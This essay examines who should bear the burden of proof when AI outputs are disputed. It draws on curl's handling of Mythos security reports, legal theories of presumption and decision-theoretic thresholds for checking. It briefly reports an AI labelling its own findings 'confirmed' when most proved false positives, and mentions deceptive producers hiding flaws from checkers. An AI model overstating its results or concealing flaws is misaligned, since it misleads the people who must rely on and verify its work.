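# Who should bear the burden of proof when an AI system's output is disputed

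## What it means to bear the burden of proof for an AI output

The burden of proof in a dispute lies on the party who loses if the evidence does not settle the question. The idea comes from law, where judges must decide cases even when nobody can establish what happened, and philosophers have applied it to argument in general. It matters for AI because AI systems now produce bug reports, computer code, exam grades and safety assessments faster than people can check them. Some of these outputs are wrong, and people also dispute some that are right. When checking is slow or expensive, somebody has to decide what to do with a disputed output before anyone knows whether it is correct.

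A small dispute from May 2026 illustrates most of the issues. curl is a free program for moving data over the internet, and more than twenty billion copies run in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Anthropic, an American AI company, was then giving selected organisations early access to Mythos, a model it thought too good at finding security flaws to release to everyone. Someone with access ran Mythos over curl's source code and sent the results to Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer. The results listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. According to a note on method in the same document, the system had rechecked every finding against the source code before recording it.

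Stenberg wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that he found the word "confirmed" a little amusing, since the AI had applied it to its own findings. He and the rest of the security team spent some hours on the five findings. They rejected three as false positives because curl's documentation already described those shortcomings, and they classed a fourth as an ordinary bug. The fifth was a low-severity vulnerability.

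### Four questions in one dispute

Who bore the burden of proof here? The answer depends on which of four questions one has in mind:

1. Which outcome holds if the evidence is inconclusive?
2. Who must produce evidence?
3. Who pays for the checking?
4. Who answers for a mistake?

Under curl's vulnerability disclosure policy, the security team investigates each claim, accepts or rejects it, and explains any rejection. A claim that nobody confirms gets no security advisory and no CVE number, which identifies a flaw in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

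Whoever reports a flaw should supply the evidence for it. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, his guide on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg asks reporters for a reproducer, a script or program that the team can run to see the flaw occur. The team needs a reproducer either way, so it has to write one if the reporter doesn't.

A project can reject reports by default and still spend its own time checking every claim. According to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), curl's security reports in late May 2026 were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and he was spending almost all his days verifying claims, writing patches, and working out when each bug first appeared. The default determines what happens to a report that nobody checks, so it saves work only if the project is willing to leave reports unchecked. Curl mostly isn't, because its maintainers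 feel responsible for their users and know that a reporter can appeal, and that if they refuse a CVE number to a real flaw, someone else will assign one.

Wrong decisions about a report harm people outside the curl project. If curl wrongly rejects a report, curl's users stay exposed. If it wrongly accepts one, security teams all over the world hurry to patch something harmless, and Stenberg concedes that curl does not really see or feel that extra work. The person who ran the Mythos scan faced no consequences for the three false positives, and Stenberg deliberately withheld their name.

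### Burdens, standards and presumptions

Lawyers split the burden of proof in two. The *burden of production* is the duty to put forward enough evidence for a point to be considered. The *burden of persuasion*, which is the burden of proof in the strict sense, determines who loses if the checker has seen all the evidence and still cannot decide. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, explain that courts need a rule for such cases because a judge may not declare a case too unclear to decide, so the law has to settle who bears the consequences of an unproven fact. They also doubt that language models can apply the rule well, because a decision-maker must first notice that the evidence falls short, and models often express high confidence in wrong answers. This is a concern whenever the checker is itself a model.

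A *standard of proof* is how strong a party's evidence must be to meet the burden. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The standard can change without shifting the burden to the other party. A software project that places the burden on reporters could accept a plausible argument or require a working attack.

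A *rebuttable presumption* is a claim that people treat as true until someone brings enough evidence against it.

The burden of production moves back and forth during a dispute, because each reply obliges the other side to respond. Suppose a reporter sends a script that makes curl misbehave. The curl team must then answer, and may reply that the documentation warns against using the program in this way. The reporter can argue that the warning covers some other case, since curl's policy leaves room to dispute what the documentation means. The burden of persuasion stays with the reporter throughout, so the report fails if the team is still in doubt after the last exchange. *A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) similarly treats presumption as shifting a burden of proof at a local level in a dialogue. As Bodlović (2020) describes ordinary argument, the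 obligation to support a position arises once somebody challenges it, so an AI output that nobody questions is accepted without anyone having defended it.

A dispute over a CVE number shows how the burden of proof moves in practice. A reporter found that curl could wrongly accept a website's security certificate if the site's name began with a dot. curl acknowledged the bug and fixed it in December 2025, but refused a CVE number because an attacker would need privileges on the victim's machine. In February 2026 the reporter took the case to MITRE, the organisation that rules on such disputes. The presumption favoured curl, but Stenberg recounts on daniel.haxx.se that the project had to give MITRE its reasons three times, in nearly the same words, before MITRE ruled in its favour on June 24.

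No rule about the burden of proof can settle a dispute over what a word means. The team rejected the three Mythos findings because it does not count documented behaviour as a vulnerability, though it did not deny that the shortcomings existed. curl deals with this by publishing a list of things it does not regard as security problems, such as small memory leaks and misuse of its programming interface. Without some agreement on what counts as a vulnerability, a reporter can meet any standard of proof and still have the report rejected.

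### Presumptions as rules for acting

The English logician and churchman Richard Whately gave the classic account of presumption in *Elements of Rhetoric*. He defined a presumption as a "pre-occupation of the ground", meaning a position that stands until someone gives sufficient reason against it. Whately insisted that this has nothing to do with probability. When a court presumes a prisoner innocent, it means only that the accusers must make their case. The court does not hold that most prisoners are innocent, and if it took innocence for granted it would let the prisoner go at once. Similarly, people who possess property keep it until a rival establishes a claim, whether or not they are likely to be the rightful owners.

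Whately compared the holder of a presumption to troops in a fortress, who may be strong enough to defend the walls but still lose a battle in the open field. An accused person who tries to prove innocence, when it would be enough to deny the charge and demand evidence, can end up looking guilty. A maintainer who tried to prove that a program contains no flaws would make the same mistake. Nobody can prove that for a sizeable program, and by trying, the maintainer gives up the simpler reply that the reporter has not shown a flaw.

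He also thought that every existing institution has the presumption in its favour, since change is not a good in itself. He concluded that the burden lay on those who rejected Christianity or questioned the government of the church by bishops, a conclusion that suited his position as an archbishop. But he saw that presumptions can conflict. Someone who wants to abolish a restriction faces the presumption against change, but can answer that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must show why it is necessary. The presumption for the status quo is therefore not always decisive, and we need some further reason to choose between the two.

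The side that doesn't bear the burden of proof can end up unprepared to defend its position. Whately noticed that people who grow up taking their religion for granted never look for reasons to believe it, so the first objections they meet strike them with unusual force. Similarly, an organisation that accepts AI outputs by default may have no evidence on file when the first serious challenge arrives.

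Whately was thinking about debates between two sides. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's 1983 article "On Presumption" focuses more on people who have to act before they know the facts. According to Matida's *El derecho como punto de partida del concepto filosófico de presunción*, she holds that to presume is to infer an unknown fact from a known one in order to act on it. The rule has roughly this form: given that P is the case, proceed as if Q were true, unless and until you have sufficient reason to think that Q is false. Crummey's *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (2025) likewise treats presumptions as practical instructions. Its legal examples include courts' presumptions that someone who has been missing for a certain number of years is dead and that a couple who went through a regular ceremony are validly married.

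A rule of this form for AI output might be: if the automated tests pass, use the code as if it were correct until someone finds a fault. Nobody has to believe that the code is correct to follow this rule. The rule also works without an opponent, which suits AI systems because people and other programs use most outputs before any dispute begins.

It also avoids the argument from ignorance, the fallacy of concluding that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, which Walton examines in *Burden of Proof*. If nobody has shown a flaw in curl's code, its maintainers may leave the code alone, but they may not conclude that it has no flaws. Stenberg says outright that it has some.

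In a later passage, reproduced in *Edna Ullmann-Margalit on Presumptions and Defeasability*, Ullmann-Margalit discusses a presumption in favour of having more knowledge. She writes that defending this presumption means defending the belief that following it will bring better results in the long run than following its opposite. By that test, a default can be good even if it gives the wrong answer in the case at hand, so a single embarrassing error is weak evidence against it.

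### Reasons for placing the burden on one side

The oldest maxim is that whoever makes a claim must prove it. Linna and Linna take this as the general starting point in law, with exceptions for weaker parties such as consumers and some allowance for the difficulty of proving a negative. The maxim discourages people from making claims and leaving others to disprove them, which matters more now that a model can generate a detailed accusation for almost nothing. Its weakness is that the burden can shift with the wording of the dispute, since "this code has a flaw" and "this code is safe to ship" are both claims.

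Whately's preference for the status quo avoids that trick because it puts the burden on whoever wants a change. For a bug report, this means the existing code stands until someone justifies changing it. But the burden can shift as the status quo changes. Before a hospital adopts a diagnostic system, the people who want it must make the case. Ten years later, following the system's diagnoses may be settled practice, and a doctor who wants to depart from one will have to explain why.

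Another approach is to presume whatever is likelier. Whately thought this was a misunderstanding, but many practical defaults rely on it. It depends on the base rate, which is the share of outputs of a given kind that are sound. Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that the share of security reports curl confirmed was somewhat above 15 percent in earlier years and below 5 percent from 2025. LWN, a news site covering Linux and free software, reported a similar estimate from one of his talks, that one report in six had once been real but now only one in 20 or 30 was. At the later rate, presuming that any given report was wrong would have been right at least nineteen times in twenty. By the spring of 2026, Stenberg was describing the reports as better than ever. A presumption based on a base rate needs revising when the rate changes, which can happen within months with AI systems.

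A different reason is to guard against the worse error, even if it is the less likely one, as people do when they carry umbrellas on days that will probably stay dry. If a disputed report describes a way for strangers to take over a computer, acting on it may be sensible even while doubting it, though how much doubt is tolerable depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

Finally, there is a case for placing the burden on the party who has the evidence or can get it most easily. Someone who has watched a program crash can usually show how. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic, using the company's new code scanner, reported a serious flaw in curl and supplied a complete environment for reproducing it. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours. The same reasoning can also place the burden on the party answering a claim rather than the one making it. If a model rejects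 someone's loan application, the lender or the developer has the records that would explain the refusal. Courts have faced that problem with other machines.

These reasons sometimes conflict. In a dispute over a bug report, the maxim about assertion, the status quo and access to evidence all favour the maintainer, as did the base rate in 2025, but fear of the worse error favours the reporter if the alleged flaw is severe. I don't expect any one reason to settle every kind of dispute, and a project does not defend its rule by citing only the reason that suits it.

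### The parties and the two defaults

Up to five parties may have a stake in a disputed output: the model that produced it, the developer who built the model, the deployer or submitter who put the output to use, the checker who examines it, and the person the decision affects. In the Mythos dispute, these were Mythos, Anthropic, the unnamed person who ran the scan, curl's security team, and everyone who uses curl. Whoever wants others to rely on the output is its *proponent*, and whoever disputes it is the *challenger*. A model can supply evidence when asked, but it cannot pay for checking or compensate anybody, so a person or an organisation has to bear those burdens.

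One party can hold two roles, as curl's team did when it was both challenger and checker and so judged complaints about its own work. One remedy is an appeal to MITRE. Another is to handle reports in public. Since October 26, 2026, curl has asked reporters to file flaws of low or medium severity publicly, and Stenberg invites outsiders to comment on the team's assessments, partly to keep the team honest.

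Anyone who receives AI outputs can adopt one of two defaults. *Accept unless refuted* means that an output stands until someone shows a fault in it, and *reject unless verified* means that it has no effect until someone shows that it is sound. The first default risks *false acceptance* of a wrong or harmful output, and the second risks *false rejection* of a sound one.

A checker also has options between them, such as deferring. In July 2026, curl's maintainers took no vulnerability reports for a month so that they could rest (Stenberg, daniel.haxx.se, 2026). Deferral is rarely neutral, however. The code runs as before while a report waits, so for users that month was no different from a month of rejections.

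A checker can also accept provisionally. When curl's team confirms a flaw of low severity, it merges a fix as soon as the fix works, and it will reassess the severity if someone makes a convincing objection. This suits decisions that people can undo, such as merging a patch, but not ones that could leak a password.

The checker can also accept a report in part, as curl did when it fixed the certificate bug but refused the CVE number. In one batch of 45 findings that Stenberg describes on daniel.haxx.se, the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and judged 36 to be just bugs. A plain yes or no on those 36 would have either alarmed curl's users needlessly or thrown away useful reports.

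## Choosing a default from the costs of error

Presuming whatever is likelier and guarding against the worse error can look like rival policies, but one short calculation covers both. Suppose a company uses a model to write small software patches, and let p be the probability that a given patch is sound. Accepting a sound patch brings a benefit B, accepting a wrong one costs L, and rejecting a patch leaves things as they were, which counts as zero. Accepting without a check is then worth, on average,

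pB − (1 − p)L

The company should accept if this is above zero, that is, if pB is greater than (1 − p)L. Collecting the terms in p gives a threshold:

p > L / (L + B)

If B and L are equal, the threshold is one half and the company can go with whichever is more likely. If a wrong patch costs ten times what a sound one brings in, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 0.91, so a patch with a 90 percent chance of being sound is just below it.

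Rejecting a report can leave a real flaw in curl unfixed. The formula still works if B measures how much better it is to accept a sound output than to reject it, including any harm that accepting it prevents, and L measures how much better it is to reject a wrong output than to accept it. A report of a severe flaw has a large B and therefore a low threshold, so it can be sensible to act on one even if it is doubtful.

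### When a check is worth its cost

Now suppose the company can pay c for a check that always gives the right answer. It will accept the patch only if the patch is sound, so checking is worth pB − c. Checking is better than rejecting the patch unexamined if c is less than pB, the average benefit lost by rejecting it. It is better than accepting the patch unexamined if c is less than (1 − p)L, the average loss from blind acceptance. The company should check only if both conditions hold.

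Here are three cases, all with B = 100 and c = 20:

| p | L | Accept | Check | Reject | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1000 | −10 | 70 | 0 | Check |
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 70 | 0 | Accept |
| 0.1 | 100 | −80 | −10 | 0 | Reject |

In the first case, nine patches in ten are sound and earn 900 in total, but the tenth costs 1000, for a net loss of 100. Paying for checks turns that loss into a sizeable gain. In the second, a check would prevent an average loss of only 10, so it isn't worth 20. In the third, a check would recover an average benefit of only 10, so the company should reject the patch without checking it. Curl kept checking security reports in 2025 although it confirmed fewer than one in twenty. By this reasoning, that made sense only if a genuine report was worth more than twenty times the cost of checking one.

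The default matters when the company doesn't check, or checks and learns nothing. If a check in the first case cost 95 instead of 20, the company should reject every patch, even though nine in ten are sound. A perfect check is most valuable when p is exactly at the threshold, where it is worth BL/(L + B), or about 91 when L is 1000 and 50 when L is 100. A check that costs more than this is not worth running, whatever p is.

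An inconclusive check calls for more care because it may itself be evidence. Suppose B is 100 and L is 200, so the threshold is two thirds, and 90 percent of patches are sound. Unexamined patches are well above the threshold. But suppose checks are inconclusive for 10 percent of sound patches and 50 percent of wrong ones, perhaps because wrong patches tend to be more tangled. Of every 100 patches checked, nine sound ones and five wrong ones then remain in doubt. A patch in this group has only a 64 percent chance of being sound, which is below the threshold. The company should therefore accept unexamined patches but reject those whose checks were inconclusive.

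Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, gives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats without testing above the upper one, and tests in between. For a perfect and harmless test, the thresholds are c/B and 1 − c/L. With the figures in the table, checking is worthwhile for patches with p between 0.2 and 0.98 when L is 1000, but only between 0.2 and 0.8 when L is 100.

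### Imperfect checks and limited hours

Real checks make mistakes. Let a be the share of wrong outputs that a check passes, and b the share of sound outputs that it fails. Acting on its result is worth

p(1 − b)B − (1 − p)aL − c

If the check in the first case fails 5 percent of sound patches and passes 10 percent of wrong ones, checking is worth 55.5 instead of 70. If it instead passes 70 percent of wrong ones, checking is worth −4.5, and the company should reject patches without checking them. Even a free check is worthless if the company would do the same thing whatever the result.

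Developers often have both a cheap, unreliable check, such as a score from another model, and an expensive, reliable one, such as an expert's review. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., 2026) proves that the best way to combine them is to reject answers whose cheap score falls below one cut-off, accept those above a higher cut-off, and use the expensive check for those in between. The proof assumes that the score is calibrated, meaning that answers scoring 0.8 are correct 80 percent of the time. To be useful, the scores must also fall near 0 or 1 fairly often. A checker that gave every answer the average success rate would be calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

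They tested an algorithm of this kind on Sudoku puzzles, with a language model proposing one digit at a time. Using the thorough check on every step solved 44.2 percent of the puzzles and took 5.32 checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1 percent with 2.87 thorough checks per puzzle, 46 percent fewer, while the quick check alone solved 33.6 percent. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the quick check's scores were less decisive, the algorithm used 2 thorough checks per problem instead of 2.8, and accuracy fell from 63.5 to 60 percent. It also sends a few outputs to the thorough check at random, even when the quick check's score is clear, to detect whether the quick check has stopped being reliable.

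An organisation can cap error rates instead of estimating B and L. Kiyani and colleagues do this, as does *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026), which covers choosing among several checkers that differ in cost and accuracy. But caps can give a false sense of security, because the share of accepted outputs that are wrong also depends on how many outputs were sound to begin with. Suppose a system wrongly accepts 15 percent of wrong outputs and wrongly rejects 15 percent of sound ones. If 90 percent of all outputs are sound, about 2 percent of the accepted outputs will be wrong. If only 10 percent are sound, 61 percent of the accepted outputs will be wrong.

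Most checkers also run out of time before they run out of outputs. Suppose checking uses up nothing but time. A check then improves on the best default by 90 in the first case of the table and by 10 in each of the other two. If all three checks take an hour, a checker with one hour should take the first case. But if the first check takes ten hours, it gains only 9 per hour, and the checker would do better to use the time for ten one-hour checks that gain 10 each. The checker should therefore rank outputs by gain per hour and work down the list until the time runs out. The default applies to the rest, so it applies to more outputs when many new ones arrive, even if each check takes as long as before.

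*PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people reading AI-generated content, includes a similar trade-off. Its simulated reader accepts, verifies or discards each item depending on trust, the stakes and how much of its limited effort remains. The stakes range from 0.95 for medicine to 0.20 for simple explanations of everyday questions, and a reader with no stakes in any subject accepts everything. This describes how a sensible reader would behave, and real readers may be less discriminating.

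### Standards of proof as prices on error

The legal scholar John Kaplan applied the same reasoning to trials in a 1968 article, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process". Ligertwood (1976), in *The Uncertainty of Proof*, sets out the derivation. Let Di be the disutility, or badness, of convicting an innocent person, and Dg the disutility of acquitting a guilty one. If P is the probability of guilt, convicting has an expected disutility of (1 − P)Di and acquitting has one of P·Dg. A jury should convict only if

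P > 1 / (1 + Dg/Di)

This is the threshold for accepting a patch, with Di replacing L and Dg replacing B. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the jury needs a probability of guilt above 10/11 to convict. If the two are equally bad, the probability must be above 1/2, which matches the usual civil standard of more likely than not.

Kaplan's account explains why the standard of proof differs between kinds of case, but it has a consequence that many lawyers dislike. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on Kaplan's article (2012), he held that in a rational system the required probability would vary with the crime and even with the defendant. Ligertwood imagines a man with a bad record, no job and no family to support, who is on trial for burglary after a spate of burglaries in the district. A jury might convict him on slight evidence because it thinks that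 wrongly convicting him would do little harm and wrongly acquitting him would do a great deal. Courts do not let juries reason in this way. Kaplan himself seems to have been uneasy about it, since, according to the same notes, he approved of hiding a defendant's criminal record from jurors but wanted them to know about mandatory minimum sentences, though both affect the calculation.

Ligertwood finds Kaplan's approach more applicable to civil cases, where Australian judges had said that a serious allegation needs stronger proof. He suggests treating the standard as a question of law, which the judge settles before asking whether the evidence meets it. A similar rule is sensible for AI outputs. An organisation can set one threshold for patches to its website and another for patches to its payment system, so that the reviewer of a particular patch judges only whether it works. Otherwise, a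 reviewer who likes the submitter or is in a hurry can find a reason to lower the standard.

When the stakes are high on both sides, there is reason to spend more on finding out the truth, but not to change the default. Lawyers often defend the strict criminal standard by saying that the stakes are high. Louis Kaplow, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, notes in his 2012 article, also called *Burden of Proof*, that high stakes make wrongful acquittals worse as well, and that multiplying both harms by the same number does not change their relative size. The same is true of patches. If B and L both rise tenfold in the second case of the table, the threshold for accepting a patch stays at one half. But accepting is now worth 800 and checking 880, so the company should start to check.

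### When the default changes what people submit

So far p has been a fixed number. Kaplow's main argument is that a standard of proof also affects how people behave before any case arises. If courts demand less evidence, they deter more harmful acts but also scare people away from harmless ones, which he calls chilling. A good standard depends on how many acts of each kind it would discourage and how much those acts matter. Asking only whether a particular defendant is more likely guilty than not leaves out these effects.

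Kaplow shows that a stricter standard can lead to more mistaken findings of liability. For example, a software project that bans people for submitting fabricated bug reports might start to require stronger evidence. Each investigation would then be less likely to end in a mistaken ban, but fabricators would have less to fear, so they would submit more reports and the project would investigate more people. If the chance of a mistake halves and the number of investigations triples, mistaken bans rise by half. Kaplow says this effect is plausible, though far from certain.

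He treats permission for future conduct separately, and this is the closest legal parallel to accepting an AI output. An official who grants a driving licence or approves a drug must consider what will happen next, and the best threshold depends on probabilities, benefits and harms, much as it does in medicine. An examiner should want more assurance before licensing someone to carry hazardous cargo than before licensing an ordinary driver. Even here, the standard can affect what people do beforehand, since drug companies consider the approval process when deciding what research to fund.

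People who submit AI outputs can adapt in the same way. In the second case, 90 of the 100 patches are sound. Accepting them all is worth 8000 and checking them all is worth 7000, so the company accepts. Once submitters realise that nobody is checking, some stop testing their patches, and the sound share falls to 70 percent. Accepting 100 patches is now worth only 4000. If checking would have kept those submitters testing, the company should have compared the 7000 from checking with 4000 rather than 8000.

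A demanding rule can also deter sound submissions. Suppose the company makes submitters document every patch for the checker, and half of the sound patches never arrive because submitters don't want to do the extra work. The company then checks 45 sound patches and 10 wrong ones, which is worth 3400, less than the 4000 from accepting everything. Kaplow concedes that the quantities in his analysis are hard to measure, and they are no easier to measure here. Still, an organisation can track whether the number and quality of submissions change after it changes its rule, and it should not assume that last year's p still holds.

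### Unknown and disputed numbers

People who check AI answers often have little idea which ones are likely to be wrong. In an experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants who saw answers with no sign of the model's uncertainty did not check wrong answers significantly more than right ones. Marking the uncertainty of individual tokens, the words and word fragments that models produce, made no significant difference. Showing uncertainty for the answer as a whole helped somewhat. Participants then reported searching the internet on 40 percent of trials with a right answer and 51 percent of those with a wrong one, which still left nearly half of the wrong answers with no reported search.

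Better estimates of p require a source other than a reader's impression. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often people should confirm an AI agent's steps, recommends using records of how the system performs in real use, since benchmark scores tend to overstate performance.

L can be harder to estimate than p, but a decision may not need an exact figure. With p = 0.9 and B = 100, accepting is better than rejecting as long as L is below 900. Two managers who disagree about whether a faulty patch would cause a loss of 200 or 500 don't need to resolve the disagreement, at least if checking is too expensive to consider. They do need to resolve it if their estimates are 500 and 1000, which fall on either side of 900. When outputs are nearly always sound, the break-even value of L is very sensitive to p. It rises from 4900 at p = 0.98 to 9900 at p = 0.99, so a one-point error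 in p can matter as much as a twofold error in L.

The estimates of probability and cost must also refer to the same event. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) warns doctors against counting an outcome twice, once in the definition of the disease and again in the harm it does. A software team can make a similar mistake. Suppose 10 percent of patches are faulty, a fifth of the faulty ones cause an outage, and an outage costs 1000. The expected loss per patch is 20. A team that multiplies the 2 percent chance of an outage by the average cost of a faulty patch (200) gets 4, because it has counted the one-in-five chance of an outage twice, and it will accept far too many patches.

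Djulbegovic and colleagues also let patients weigh harms and benefits differently, so two reasonable patients with the same test results can have different thresholds. They report that doctors have not used the threshold model widely because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. Doctors may reason badly, or they may have reasons that the model omits. Either way, an organisation that adopts the formula should expect its staff to depart from it.

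### Losses that fall on someone else

Whoever applies the formula is likely to use their own B and L. Suppose that in the first case of the table, the company bears only 50 of the 1000 lost to a wrong patch, and its customers bear the rest. For the company, accepting a patch unexamined is worth 85, and a check would save it an average of 5 at a cost of 20, so it will never check. But if we count everyone's losses, each unexamined patch does an average of 10 more harm than good.

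*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses the same conflict inside an institution. A worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result, and the institution has its own gains and losses from the outcome. In the paper's illustrative figures, the AI succeeds 65 percent of the time and the worker 75 percent. If the worker cannot spot the AI's errors and doing the task by hand takes 4 units of effort, then by the model's equations, handing the task over unchecked leaves the worker 2.6 units better off and the institution 1.4 units worse off. The worker is responding to the incentives, rather than being lazy or mistaken about the AI.

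Huang and colleagues also find that small differences in workers' ability to check can lead them to switch abruptly from doing a task by hand to handing it over and checking the result. Better AI does not reliably help, because some workers may check less when they use it. These results are about a model, but they give a reason not to let the person who saves the effort choose the default alone. An institution can set the default itself, or make the person who accepts an output pay for more of the damage, for instance by requiring a deposit.

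### Rare catastrophes

The average result of accepting an AI system's outputs can depend almost entirely on an event that nobody has seen. Suppose each accepted output brings a gain of 100 but carries a tiny chance of a disaster with a loss of 10 million. The expected loss from disaster is 10 per output if that chance is one in a million, but 1,000 if it is one in 10,000. Accepting is worthwhile on average only if the chance is below one in 100,000. To be 95 percent confident that it is, the organisation would need about 300,000 similar outputs without a disaster, and would have to assume that future outputs resemble past ones.

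The formula still holds in such cases, but its answer is only as reliable as a guess about the tail. *When Should Users Check?* suggests that future work explore compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, regardless of the system's estimated accuracy. Such checks seem reasonable where one mistake could be irreversible and a competent check exists. They don't justify rejecting every output that might conceivably lead to disaster, because rejecting a correct output, such as a report of a severe security flaw, can also be disastrous.

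### When a person is owed proof

Some people object to the whole approach when the output is an accusation. Suppose a bank's model flags an account holder as a fraudster, and 95 percent of people in similar circumstances have turned out to be fraudsters. If the bank closes accounts when the probability of fraud is above 91 percent, it can close this one without any evidence about what the customer did. The customer can fairly complain that the bank has judged them by other people's conduct.

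Tribe, in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), argued that mathematical methods conflict with other important values of a trial, so courts should not generally use them even if they made verdicts more accurate. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, defends a version of Kaplan's approach but shows that a small difference in the probability of guilt a judge starts with can change the verdict. In one example, with a threshold of 0.9, the same evidence yields a final probability of 0.91 if the judge starts at 0.13 and 0.84 if the judge starts at 0.12. He also admits that statistics about similar people could in principle put a defendant over the threshold before the trial begins, which would defeat the presumption of innocence.

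Günther proposes that judges stop taking their starting point from statistics. If the threshold for conviction is 0.9, the judge should start from a probability of guilt of 0.1, however common guilt may be among similar people. To convict, the judge then needs evidence that is more than 81 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent. If a fraud detector flagged 81 percent of fraudsters and 1 percent of honest customers, its ratio would be exactly 81, so a flag would not be enough without further evidence.

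This protection means the bank will leave some accounts open that it has good statistical reason to close. Günther accepts a similar drawback in criminal trials, where he counts only retributive justice and the avoidance of undeserved punishment, not benefits such as deterrence. A bank, a school or an employer may weigh things differently. But a customer has a claim to a fair hearing that a code patch does not, so setting defaults by expected cost for code does not justify doing the same for accusations.

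## Is checking an output cheaper than producing it?

Some argue that whoever submits AI output should bear the burden of proof because the output takes so little work to produce. A model can write a plausible scientific paper in hours, while a reader may need days to check it, so it seems fair for the submitter to spend some of the time saved showing that the paper is sound. Others reply that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so the work is manageable for the checker.

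Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that the filters science relies on have weakened because papers are easier to produce. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise, labour and time, which put off many people who had nothing to report. AI has reduced the work of writing papers much more than the work of checking them. Some reviewers have handed the checking to AI too. Ma cites an analysis that found 21 percent of the reviews for a major AI conference to be AI-generated.

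In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI alignment researcher Jan Leike says that, as a general principle, evaluation is easier than generation. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large code base, but if another model points out a possible bug, they can judge whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it.

### Generating, verifying and refuting

Leike's example is about confirming that a bug exists, whereas Ma is worried about confirming that a whole argument holds. Because these tasks differ, it helps to consider separately how much work it takes to generate an output, to verify it if it is sound, and to refute it if it is not.

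If a program is supposed to multiply any two 64-bit numbers, a single wrong product refutes the claim that it works, and anyone can quickly confirm the error. Testing can't verify the claim in practice, because there are 2^128 possible pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. Passed tests are still evidence that the program is unlikely to fail often in ordinary use. They are much weaker evidence that it is secure, because an attacker will look for an input that nobody tested.

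If the claim is that a program *has* a flaw, verifying becomes cheap and refuting becomes expensive:

| Claim | To verify it if true | To refute it if false |
|---|---|---|
| This program has a flaw | Show one failing input | Prove that every input works |
| This program has no flaws | Prove that every input works | Show one failing input |
| This diet improves health | Run a trial for years | Run a trial for years |

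One example can prove that something exists, and one counterexample can refute a claim about every case. This is a good reason to ask people who report bugs for a way to reproduce them, as curl does. It is also a reason to ask challengers to disprove a claim that a program is safe, since they need only one failure. But finding that failure can take months, even if confirming it takes seconds. Accepting such claims until someone refutes them is reasonable only if people are looking for failures.

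### Problems with quick checks

The belief that checking is easier than producing comes largely from computer science. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

In computer science, a yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is a short piece of evidence (a certificate) that a computer can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that for some questions, checking a certificate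 is far easier than finding the answer.

However, NP includes only questions whose "yes" answers have quickly checkable evidence, so we can't generalize from it to tasks that lack such evidence. "No" answers to NP questions may also lack it. For example, a completed grid proves that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows of a kind of short proof that works for every very large Sudoku that has no solution.

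Alignment researcher John Wentworth denies that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models from human feedback, to this question. He understands Christiano to believe that verifying solutions is generally easy, which would mean people can safely delegate a lot of work to others, including AI systems.

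Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. This is easy because the writer can choose a simple case, such as a program that prints a word and stops. But a general checker has to handle any program it is given, and no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it halts.

A checker can reject an output that is too hard to check. Someone who asked for a program that halts, and received one too tangled to follow, can ask for a simpler one or for a proof. This puts a burden of production on the producer, and it answers Wentworth's example fairly well. It works less well against a producer who is trying to deceive, because a program with a well-hidden flaw may look simple enough to accept. Experience is a poor guide to how often this happens, since people don't notice the flaws that fool them.

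Cook's primes also show that how hard a claim is to check can depend on what the producer hands over. Suppose someone claims that a 2,000-digit number is the product of exactly two primes. They could have produced it in moments by multiplying two primes they chose. Nobody knows a practical way to confirm the claim from the number alone, because that would mean factoring it. But if the producer also supplies the two primes, a computer can confirm the claim within seconds. The producer already has the primes, so it makes little sense to accept the number without them.

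### Tasks that are slow to check

Many outputs don't come with anything as easy to check as those two primes. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei compares how long tasks take to do and to check. A Sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and it might take years to find out whether a diet of only bison and broccoli is good for people. Wei also quotes Brandolini's law, according to which refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it.

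Wei also says that building a site like Instagram takes engineers years, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. But a layperson can verify only what is visible on the screen, such as whether photos load, and not whether strangers can read private messages.

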